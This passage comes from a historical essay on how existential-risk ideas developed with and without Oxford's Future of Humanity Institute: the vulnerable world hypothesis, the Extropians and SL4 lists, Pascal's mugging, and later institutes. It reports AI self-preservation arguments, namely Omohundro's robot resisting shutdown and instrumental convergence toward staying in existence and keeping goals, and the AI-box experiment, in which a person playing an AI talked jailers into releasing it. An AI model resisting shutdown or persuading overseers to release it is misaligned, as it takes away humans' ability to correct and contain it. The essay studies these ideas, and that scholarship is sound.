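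Some people worried, rightly, that readers would remember the panopticon better than the caveats. On 25 December 2018, Analytics India Magazine ran the headline "AI Doomsday Can Be Avoided If We Establish 'World Government'", with Bostrom's name after it, according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

### Defensive technology

In the urn metaphor, disaster looks inevitable because anyone who keeps drawing will eventually find the black ball. If the chance of drawing it is 1% per decade, the chance is 63% over a thousand years and 99% over five thousand.

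But inventions affect each other. A LessWrong commenter suggested that some white balls lighten the balls still in the urn, as a century of medical progress has made a man-made pandemic less dangerous. If the risk of drawing a black ball starts at 1% per decade but protective inventions cut it by a tenth every decade, the chance of ever drawing one is only about 10%.

Bostrom accepts that the urn is a simplification and favours protective technology himself. But he replies that attack may keep its advantage over defence in some areas, however advanced technology becomes. For example, nobody has found a good defence against nuclear explosions. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards easy destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

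Another commenter complained that Bostrom never mentions settling space, the obvious alternative to a global dictatorship. Colonies could protect humanity from many black balls, although probably not from a hostile superintelligence. But they would do little for the people still on Earth, and the hypothesis is about devastation rather than extinction.

### Can anyone test it?

Nielsen observes that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would prove that a black ball existed, but not that humanity had been almost certain to find it, and the people who could have used the evidence would be dead. A long run of safe inventions wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, because the next one might be catastrophic.

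Nielsen also notes that most possible technologies will never exist, because there are too many to search through. This exposes a gap in Bostrom's argument. He first says that the urn contains at least one black ball, then gives the precise version, in which humanity will at some point acquire the dangerous capabilities. The first claim doesn't imply the second, since humanity might never draw the ball.

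Still, people can find an untestable claim more or less plausible. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so an inhabitant who learned enough chemistry might be able to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a safe history is weak evidence of a safe future. He calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and complains that many people assume it without argument.

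### AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's paper mentions AI mostly in passing. In one footnote, he treats a race to build superintelligence as a type-2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a more reckless competitor.

By 2025 this kind of reasoning was common in AI policy. In an essay that April, Nielsen argued that even a perfectly obedient AI could be disastrous if it helped people discover cheap ways to cause mass destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a month earlier, addresses two of Bostrom's types under other names. It recommends that rival states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI (type 2a) and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists (type 1).

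Others preferred better defences. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had commented on Bostrom's draft, argued in 2025 that matching any given AI system soon becomes so cheap that controls would have to grow increasingly intrusive. She wanted society to prepare for dangerous abilities before they become widespread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favoured resilience and warned that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, which is also Bostrom's worry about world government.

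The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 look like a grey ball, since safer standards already exist.

### How much was new

The vulnerable world hypothesis is mostly a name and an image for a common worry, plus a careful analysis. Joy, Rees and others had already described cheap mass destruction, Persson and Savulescu had made a case for surveillance, and Sagan had made the general claim. Nielsen says that many people had discussed the idea but he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's, which seems about right. Bostrom added an exact statement of the conditions that make technology dangerous, and the four types of vulnerability. The types are more useful than his 33 kinds of information hazard, because you can tell from the type which remedies have a chance of working. For example, policing might stop a lone killer but can't stop two superpowers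 from attacking each other, which a treaty might prevent.

The image of the urn may also have mattered more than images usually do, because people can remember and repeat it, whereas hardly anyone repeats von Neumann's phrase about an underorganised world. Bostrom retold the microwave oven story in a TED interview, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara as *How civilization could destroy itself*.

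Without FHI, Bostrom would probably still have written some version of the paper, since he had the urn metaphor and the microwave example by 2012. It might have been shorter and less careful. The published paper's acknowledgments list more than thirty people, many of them from FHI, including specialists in biosecurity and AI policy whom an ordinary philosophy department wouldn't have had.

Without Bostrom, the parts of the hypothesis would have remained separate for a while. Torres and Christiano were both working on the problem before 2019, and others would have had to take it up by about 2023 because of arguments about AI. Bostrom therefore seems to have been three to five years ahead. Someone else's version would probably have focused on terrorists with engineered viruses and given less attention to first strikes, bad incentives and accidents.

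Removing Oxford would also have affected the closest rival, Savulescu, who directed the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Sandberg records that the centre shared offices with FHI for years. The two groups had reached similar conclusions about surveillance, and Savulescu's published first.

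## What the online forums and MIRI would have produced

If FHI had never opened, its ideas might have appeared on the internet instead. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians mailing list, and MIRI is five years older than FHI. But people on the list were reading Bostrom's messages by the late 1990s, and in 2006 FHI helped launch the blog where Yudkowsky did his best-known writing. This makes it hard to say what the forums would have produced on their own.

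### Extropians, SL4 and MIRI

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991. Its members included Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of some 256,000 messages. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) called them "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments.

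The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was 17. The singularity is the point at which minds far more intelligent than ours appear and nobody can predict what happens next. In February 2000 he started the mailing list SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", his label for the most startling ideas about future technology. An early member remembers in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology so far beyond what they knew. MIRI was founded that July.

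At first Yudkowsky mainly wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, and *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out the technologies and resources this would take. He later wrote long documents on making one safe, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The second proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He published both through MIRI, without a journal or a university press.

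### An argument in December 1998

In December 1998 Bostrom was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky was 19. They disagreed on the Extropians list about whether a superintelligence would be good.

Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would probably work out what was right and do it. He therefore argued that people should design it to look for correct moral answers rather than to hold whatever values they happened to prefer. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that it would be immoral to ensure that a superintelligence was kind to humans. Bostrom replied that very intelligent people can be wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognise what was good without wanting to do it. He thought its designers should therefore give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival.

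Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people gave a machine the wrong values. With a badly worded definition of "human", it might keep people alive but forbid them to relieve their boredom, leaving them "endlessly screaming" for eternity. The next day Bostrom (1998) admitted that if people got the values wrong, "possibly we're fucked". But he thought Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely, and suggested safeguards such as a clause that let humans overrule the machine's other laws by vote.

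Bostrom and Yudkowsky each had half of the view they later shared. Bostrom saw that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and Yudkowsky saw that such goals are very hard to write down. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed at length how a machine might fulfil its instructions in ways nobody wanted.

Yudkowsky took several years to accept Bostrom's half. In early 2001 he told the list that his "default assumption" had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI, his name for AI that people deliberately design to be safe. He dates his full conversion to some time after 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces it to a science fiction story he was trying to write about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thought. Working on the story led him to see a mind as a mechanism that could steer the future anywhere, depending on its goals. He realised that the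 AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky was at first wrong about the question that later mattered most to MIRI, and Bostrom was one of the people who told him so. But Yudkowsky says something other than Bostrom's criticism was decisive, which suggests that he would have changed his mind without Bostrom, though perhaps later.

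### Early versions of three ideas

Yudkowsky came close to three of the five ideas before Bostrom published them.

Yudkowsky recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that in 1997 or 1998 other technology enthusiasts were claiming that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life" was at risk. This is almost the wording of Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. But Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2008, so he may have been describing an old thought in Bostrom's words.

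The astronomical waste message is firmer evidence, because it dates from March 1999. The forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he didn't care whether the singularity came "now or in ten thousand years". He worried instead that humanity might destroy itself first. Bostrom's paper centres on the same comparison and adds the arithmetic.

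Yet Yudkowsky told another member that it made sense to create a superintelligence as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, while his most realistic date for a superintelligent AI was 2020. He thought the danger would grow while people waited, so the fastest route was also the safest. Bostrom had disagreed the previous December, when he said that people should take as many precautions as they had time for.

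Bostrom posted in the same thread that week, so he very likely saw the message about ten thousand years. His paper on astronomical waste may have drawn on it, and the two can't count as independent discoveries.

Yudkowsky gave his version of the vulnerable world hypothesis in July 1999, in a discussion of why we see no aliens. He argued that every advance in technology had favoured attack over defence and made global destruction cheaper (Yudkowsky 1999). If the trend continued, "one guy with a basement lab" would eventually be able to blow up the planet. He added that mass destruction by accident was becoming easier too. Thirteen years later, Bostrom talked to *The Atlantic* about the idea of making nuclear weapons in a microwave oven.

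| Idea | Yudkowsky's version | What he had | What he lacked | Bostrom's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 1997–98, as he recalled it in 2008 | Intelligent life might not survive | A name, and losses other than extinction | 2001 |
| Astronomical waste | March 1999 | Survival matters, delay doesn't | The number of lives, and any wish to slow down | 2002 |
| Vulnerable world | July 1999 | Destruction keeps getting cheaper | Types, exact conditions and remedies | 2012 |

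The missing remedies are not surprising. Yudkowsky's message about basement labs ends with a signature that includes the words "Voting for Libertarians", and people who wanted less government were unlikely to suggest anything like Bostrom's panopticon, in which everyone would wear a camera. Some did think about enforcement. In October 2000 Eugene Leitl, another member, wrote, apparently half joking, that the standard procedure was to "nuke preemptively" anyone who was credibly developing self-replicating robots that could eat the biosphere.

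The list may also have contained early versions of the ideas of information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Someone in its 256,000 messages probably worried about publishing something dangerous.

Bostrom's words also spread quickly to the list. Less than three months after Bostrom announced his paper on existential risks there, Yudkowsky was using the term on the list to explain why space colonies would make humanity safer.

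### After 2006

Yudkowsky and FHI were working together before the blogs began. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) was a draft chapter for the book on global catastrophes that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The draft is dated 31 August, about ten weeks before Overcoming Bias opened. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

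LessWrong started in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, and Hanson kept the older blog. Their best-known exchange on Overcoming Bias, in late 2008, was about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. MIRI later published the debate as a book, but it makes no sense to credit the debate to one institute, since Hanson was an FHI research associate and Yudkowsky worked for MIRI.

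Ideas from LessWrong are therefore poor evidence of what the forums could have done alone. But Yudkowsky's reasons for blogging had little to do with FHI. According to the wiki's history, he had left SL4 to work on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach people to reason well so that some of them could eventually help. He would probably have written much the same essays on his own website. Through FHI's blog, he gained a co-author who disagreed with him and readers who had never heard of SL4.

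### Pascal's mugging

Some ideas have both a forum version and an academic version, and comparing the two shows what the academic one added. Yudkowsky posted "Pascal's Mugging" on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too long to write out in digits.

The threat is almost certainly false, but the expected number of deaths is still enormous. On one mathematical theory of probability, a hypothesis becomes about half as likely with each extra bit of information needed to describe it. If the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, its probability is about one in 10³⁰¹. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write and is incomparably larger than 10³⁰¹. Anyone who simply maximises expected value should therefore pay, and Yudkowsky was worried about building an AI that would.

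Bostrom published his version in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2009. In the three-page dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's dialogue is much easier to teach. It leaves out AI and the theory of probability, and replaces the threat with a promise. But it also leaves out the explanation of why the problem is so hard to escape, which is that huge numbers can be described in few words. The dialogue also omits a reply that grew out of Hanson's comments on the blog. If someone claims that your choice will decide the fate of N people, the chance that you are the person in that position should be roughly one in N, which cancels out the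 N.

Yudkowsky devised, named and analysed Pascal's mugging on Overcoming Bias two years before Bostrom's journal article, which mainly brought it to an audience of philosophers, although Overcoming Bias was itself linked to the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom gave names to two claims about AI in "The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 article in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

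Bostrom had posted both ideas to the Extropians list by March 1999. He had argued for the first against Yudkowsky. When another member doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms, Bostrom answered that if it were even slightly better off with ours, we could all be dead. A month earlier, when someone asked what would happen when an AI decided to improve its own goals, he had replied, "Improve according to what standard?" A machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it will usually try to keep them. In 2012 Bostrom made this one of his convergent subgoals.

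The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro developed the second claim in 2008. He argued that even a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it couldn't win any games afterwards. His paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which Goertzel helped to organise. So researchers could publish such ideas without going through Oxford or a philosophy journal.

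In the 2012 article, Bostrom separated and defined the two claims. He replaced Omohundro's "drives" with reasons a machine would have to act, and he discussed exceptions, such as that a machine might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner. These were improvements, but little in them required thirteen years.

In March 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about AI risk, on LessWrong. Its references give a rough idea of which versions of those ideas people used. For convergent subgoals, it refers readers to Bostrom's article, not Omohundro's. It also uses two terms from *Superintelligence*, which was not published until two years later. It cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in FHI's book four times, and his 2001 and 2011 papers once each. It cites no mailing list messages, though Muehlhauser had just uploaded several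 years of them.

This is a tiny sample from one author, and Muehlhauser may have preferred academic sources because he wanted MIRI to look respectable. But by 2012 even the head of MIRI, writing for LessWrong, chose to cite the Oxford version. Ordinary citation counts would exaggerate the difference, because scholars cite articles and most databases don't index blogs.

The difference was larger among philosophers. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls extinction by evil robots "standard fare for outlandish science fiction" but says the scenario in Bostrom's book is worth taking very seriously. He gives reasons to hope that a superintelligence would be ethical. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued about much the same thing on a mailing list eighteen years earlier, but a philosopher was far more likely to come across the book.

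### Ideas that spread without a university

In 2002 some SL4 members thought people could keep a superintelligence safely locked inside a computer and talk to it. Yudkowsky offered to play the machine in a text chat while someone else played its jailer. He persuaded two people to let him out, and never revealed how. The novelist Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that such confinement wouldn't work, but people remembered Yudkowsky's experiment. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on the problem in 2012.

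Roko's basilisk is another example. Like Pascal's mugging, both are good stories that people can retell without having read the original. The urn of inventions would probably have done well on a forum for the same reason, but the 33 types of information hazard would not have.

### Why the forums might have been enough

The forums reached people with money. GiveWell is a charity evaluator whose staff later created Open Philanthropy, FHI's most important funder. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010) reported that its author knew about risks from AI only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with MIRI's president. Readers had asked GiveWell several times whether MIRI was worth a donation. None of this required reading a paper from Oxford, though one of the two blogs was partly FHI's work.

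In January 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed existential risk with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The transcript, *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), begins with Karnofsky saying he preferred to think about global catastrophic risks, a broader category than existential ones. So he knew Bostrom's definition but wasn't persuaded to use it.

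Some AI researchers were reading too. Yudkowsky's essay about his conversion mentions Shane Legg's collection of definitions of intelligence. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later.

Forums are also faster than journals. In March 1999 a member who called himself den Otter proposed escaping to Mars before the nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky replied within four hours that the chance of this working was effectively zero. The journal that published the paper on the unilateralist's curse put it online fourteen months after receiving it.

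### Why they might not have been

Even good ideas on the Extropians mailing list were hard for outsiders to read. In the early years, members paid to join and weren't allowed to copy messages to anyone outside. Nobody archived those messages. When Yudkowsky found this out in 1999, he compared it to the burning of a great library. The later archive was public, but a setting on the website kept it out of search engines until Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing member, made a copy in 2012. For thirteen years, almost nobody could find Bostrom's message about atoms unless they had been on the list or knew where to look.

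The language of these discussions would have put off many outsiders who did find them. In the argument with den Otter, superintelligent beings are "Powers", and to become one is to "Transcend". Yudkowsky set up SL4 for people who didn't need the basics explained.

Readers also had little interest in the kind of scholarship FHI did well. Dai told Muehlhauser that his history probably hadn't been worth the time to write, since most people on LessWrong didn't care who had thought of an idea first. Muehlhauser answered that it would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He conceded that he had found no good idea in the old literature that was new to him. His reply got slightly more votes than Dai's complaint, so some readers evidently did care.

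The lack of peer review seems to have mattered less than one might think, because the Extropians criticised each other constantly. Bostrom's objection to Yudkowsky in 1998 was as good as a referee's. But an author can't publish in a journal until the editor is satisfied, whereas Yudkowsky was free to ignore Bostrom and keep planning to build a superintelligence. A philosophy journal in 1998, though, might well have rejected both of them for writing about superintelligence at all.

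Forums can also fade when their main author loses interest. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been. It recovered only after a relaunch in 2017 with a full-time team, though it has since outlasted FHI.

### What would have come of it

Without FHI, Yudkowsky would still have had MIRI, SL4 and a great deal to write. Something like LessWrong would probably have existed by 2010 or 2011, with a smaller audience at first. Its users could still have read Bostrom's papers on existential risk and astronomical waste, and they were well placed to think of the unilateralist's curse. They would not have developed Yudkowsky's remark about basement labs into a hypothesis with four types of vulnerability, since nobody there had much reason to do so.

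If Bostrom had never been on the list, its members would still have worried about extinction, first from nanotechnology and then from AI, but they would have been slower to put safety before speed. Yudkowsky might have gone on trying to build a superintelligence as fast as he could for another year or two, which would have done little damage because he was nowhere near succeeding. Losing someone who rewrote the list's arguments for people who weren't on it would have mattered more. Hanson was an academic and could have done some of this, but he was more sceptical about sudden danger from AI. Omohundro could have supplied the argument about subgoals.

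The easiest alternative to picture is Bostrom without an Oxford affiliation, because he was in London and at Yale until about 2002. He was already developing his ideas then, but most of their readers were transhumanists.

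## What academic philosophy and other fields would have produced

Philosophers had a strong argument for preventing extinction before any of the forums existed. Parfit published his comparison of two nuclear wars in 1984, and McMahan's longer discussion followed in 1986. But nobody founded a research group on the subject, and no philosopher wrote a book surveying the threats until Leslie in 1996. Universities did little with the argument in the twenty years before FHI, so they might have done just as little in the next twenty without it.

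### The gap after 1984

The best-known evidence of neglect is Bostrom's 2002 complaint that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. The encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* makes the same comparison. The comparison is a little unfair, because many scientists were studying nuclear winter and asteroids without calling their subject human extinction.

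Some relevant work also appeared during the gap. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) cites several works from those years, including a chapter on possible people by the moral philosopher R. M. Hare and the proceedings of a 1998 Royal Society of Canada symposium on human survival. Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott contributed to the proceedings.

Leslie and Gott both asked what our place in history implies about how long humanity will last. Leslie defended the "doomsday argument", which works roughly like this. Perhaps 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will be 200 billion in total, a randomly chosen person has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion. If there will be 100 trillion, the chance is one in a thousand. So if I treat my own place in the order of births as random, I should shift my odds towards the smaller total by a factor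 of 500.

Most people who hear this argument think it must contain a mistake, and philosophers enjoyed looking for it. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on this kind of reasoning. So academic philosophy did fill some of the gap with work on a puzzle about probability, but solving that puzzle wouldn't have made anyone safer.

### Why so few philosophers followed it up

Parfit's book suggests one explanation. The comparison of the two wars takes up about two pages near the end, while the puzzles about future people take up roughly ninety. Other philosophers mostly worked on the puzzles, which were hard to avoid because the usual argument against extinction assumes that creating happy people is good, and that assumption soon leads to them.

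Parfit's argument starts with 10 billion people whose lives are each worth 100. Adding another 10 billion whose lives are worth 80 doesn't seem to make things worse, since their lives are good and nobody else loses anything. Giving everyone a life worth 91 then seems like an improvement, because the total goes up slightly and the inequality disappears. So 20 billion people at 91 are better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and this population should be the best of all. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he never found a satisfactory way to avoid it.

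The philosopher S. J. Beard describes the result in the Hear This Idea interview *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*. One manuscript on the Repugnant Conclusion goes through 400 pages of formal arguments before giving up on objective ethical truth. By the time Beard finished a doctorate on population ethics in the 2010s, the field looked like a "dead-end" for a new philosopher. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the published record well. Philosophers are still looking for the right theory of future people, which they thought they had to find before they could apply it.

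The end of the Cold War also made extinction less topical. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded a group called International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide. In 1991 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to destruction, to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been according to Beard and Torres. But the end of the Cold War can't explain why philosophers who wrote about nuclear weapons from 1984 to 1991, when the threat was still obvious, mostly discussed whether deterrence was moral. That question also became much less urgent when the Soviet Union collapsed.

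Career incentives are harder to assess. Parfit worked at All Souls, an Oxford college that didn't make him teach or publish on a schedule, and few philosophers had that freedom. Still, philosophy journals published a lot about nuclear deterrence in the 1980s, so writing about disasters wasn't bad for a career. But someone who accepted Parfit's argument would then want to know which disasters were most likely and how to prevent them. That takes biology, physics and engineering, and few philosophy departments would have hired anyone to do it. Beard had a similar problem outside universities, working for think tanks and members of the House of Lords, and recalls that "none of these people wanted a philosopher".

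These obstacles had weakened by 2005. The attacks of September 2001 and growing concern about the climate had made catastrophe topical again, and economists and risk analysts could study it without first solving the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Pricing an asteroid

Jason Matheny was one of these outsiders. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH* describes him as a doctoral student in health economics at Johns Hopkins University. He analysed extinction much as a health economist would analyse a disease, by asking how much it costs to save a year of life.

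Matheny considers a $20 billion defence system that would halve a one in a million chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity this century. He assumes that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of 10 billion. The system would then save 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each. Even if humanity had only a thousand years left, saving a year of life would cost $4,000, while American health programmes often spend over $100,000 to do so.

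Matheny cites both of Bostrom's early papers, as well as chapters by Hanson and Yudkowsky from FHI's forthcoming book on global catastrophes. But he also cites Parfit, Leslie, Rees, Posner and several NASA reports, and his calculation doesn't need anything from FHI. He was soon working with people there, and in September 2008 he wrote *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* with Ćirković and Sandberg. Of the two papers, only the 2007 one is good evidence of what would have happened without the institute.

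### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman provides the clearest case of independent work. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people should pay to avoid a disaster that is very unlikely but whose damage has no obvious upper limit.

He averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and found about a 5% chance of more than 7°C. Thawing permafrost could release more greenhouse gases, so he guessed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries. He called these figures crude, and later research has made such extremes look much less likely. But his main point doesn't depend on them. Nobody has observed a world 15°C warmer, so data can't rule out such extremes with much confidence. If their probability falls slowly enough as the damage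 grows, the expected loss is infinite unless the economist sets a limit on how bad the worst case could be.

Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem", because the answer then depends on a limit that nobody knows. Suppose welfare is −1 divided by consumption, and today's consumption is 1. If a catastrophe that ends all life counts as −1,000 and has a probability of 0.5%, expected welfare is about −6. People would have the same welfare if they faced no risk but consumed a sixth of what they do now, so they should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If the catastrophe counts as −10,000, they should be willing to give up 98%.

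This is close to Bostrom's view that a small chance of total disaster can outweigh everything else, but Weitzman reached it without counting future people in distant galaxies. He listed other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nanotechnology, strangelets and "runaway computer systems", and referred readers to Posner, a review of Posner's book and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for more about them. He didn't cite Bostrom or anyone else at FHI. He thought climate change was more serious than these other dangers, though he admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

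The economics database EconPapers lists 721 citations of Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, and the paper had some influence at FHI. *Existential Risk*, the online version of Bostrom's 2013 paper, cites Matheny, Posner and Weitzman together when it argues that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal.

### Beckstead at Rutgers

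Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, is what one might have expected a philosopher to write in 1990. Beckstead argued that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long run, a view now called longtermism. In one estimate, he assumed a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, a further 1% chance that it survives for 100 trillion, which makes the expected future at least 10 billion years long. He also distinguished "targeted" ways of improving the future, such as preventing a particular disaster, from "broad" ones, such as improving education or political institutions.

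Beckstead wrote his dissertation at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where McMahan was then a professor, so he could have learned of Parfit's ideas without FHI. But he also built on Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste, which is older than FHI, and he was active in effective altruism, which Ord had helped to found. After Rutgers he worked at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy. He could have written the dissertation without the institute, but probably not without Bostrom's work. He might well have written about the Repugnant Conclusion instead, which was a more common topic.

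### The sister institutes

Seth Baum was a geography student at Pennsylvania State University when he reviewed FHI's book on global catastrophes. Baum (2009) called it a very welcome addition to a subject that had attracted "a modest amount of recent attention", and named five earlier works, none from FHI, by Leslie, Rees, Posner, Matheny and Sunstein. Two years later, he and the risk analyst Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American nonprofit outside any university. Its early work included a model of how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake.

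GCRI shared few staff with FHI but took its name from the subject of FHI's 2008 book. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) says that "global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before the book came out. Baum had read the other authors, so he might well have started a similar organisation under another name.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had closer ties to FHI. The philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012. Rees had published a book on the subject before FHI existed, but Tallinn had become worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky, who was writing on a blog that FHI had helped to launch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed research programmes at FHI before running CSER, and Beard began a job at FHI by applying for a longer one at CSER. The centre also took the term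 "existential risk" from Bostrom. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, still uses Bostrom's 2013 definition.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), Oxford's second institute, was the most academic of the three. Hilary Greaves founded it in 2018, having moved from the philosophy of physics to ethics to do more good. She had previously led a population ethics project based at FHI, and the project had hired Beard. So FHI was paying for work on the puzzles that had distracted philosophers from extinction.

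The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists well over a hundred papers, many in leading journals of philosophy and economics. They include Thorstad's critique of the astronomical waste argument, so GPI also funded some of the best criticism of Bostrom. Its psychologists studied unilateral decisions. Despite this record, GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI, and its history gives no reason for the closure.

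| Work or institute | Started by | Connection with FHI | Without FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's paper, 2007 | A health economist at Johns Hopkins | Cites Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky | Much the same |
| Weitzman's theorem, 2009 | An economist at Harvard | None apparent | The same |
| GCRI, 2011 | Baum and Barrett | Took its name from FHI's book | Likely, under another name |
| CSER, 2012 | Price, Rees and Tallinn | Hired several people from FHI | Likely, but perhaps years later |
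| Beckstead's dissertation, 2013 | A philosopher at Rutgers | Builds on Bostrom's 2003 paper | Likely, if Bostrom still existed |
| GPI, 2018 | Greaves | Founder had led a project at FHI | Doubtful |

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three overlapping waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and drew on transhumanism and utilitarianism. The second grew out of effective altruism after 2009 and brought far more money and a habit of comparing causes by expected value. In the third, researchers from environmental science, disaster studies and public policy ask what makes societies fragile, and many don't accept that the goal is to create as much value as possible.

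The third wave is probably the best guide to what universities would have done without FHI, because its methods come from fields that already existed. In 2014, Baum and the earth scientist Itsuki Handoh combined the study of global catastrophes with "planetary boundaries", limits on environmental damage that researchers in Stockholm had proposed. Three disaster lawyers in Copenhagen separated the hazard (a huge volcanic eruption) from the vulnerability (everyone depends on harvests) and the exposure (less sunlight reaches the ground).

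A Cambridge group led by Shahar Avin sorted catastrophes by which vital system fails, how the failure spreads and why people fail to stop it. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and cities burning in a nuclear war can all block sunlight, so one plan for producing food in the dark would help with all three. Bostrom's 2002 scheme sorts disasters by how they end, which makes such connections harder to see. But a scheme built around failing systems has no obvious place for a future in which those systems all work but nobody is conscious.

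Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological and make humans seem ingenious. She wanted more work on "unsexy" risks such as soil erosion and freshwater shortages.

Beard and Torres are part of the third wave, so they have some reason to make it look distinct. They also count Bostrom's four types of vulnerability as third-wave work, though they object that he still concentrates on hazards. Much of the third wave was a reaction to the first two. Disaster researchers had studied floods and famines for decades without asking whether everyone might die, and they might have taken longer to ask if FHI hadn't existed. By 2025 even the United Nations' disaster agency had jointly commissioned an introduction to the subject, Sundaram and Mani's *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

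### What citations can't show

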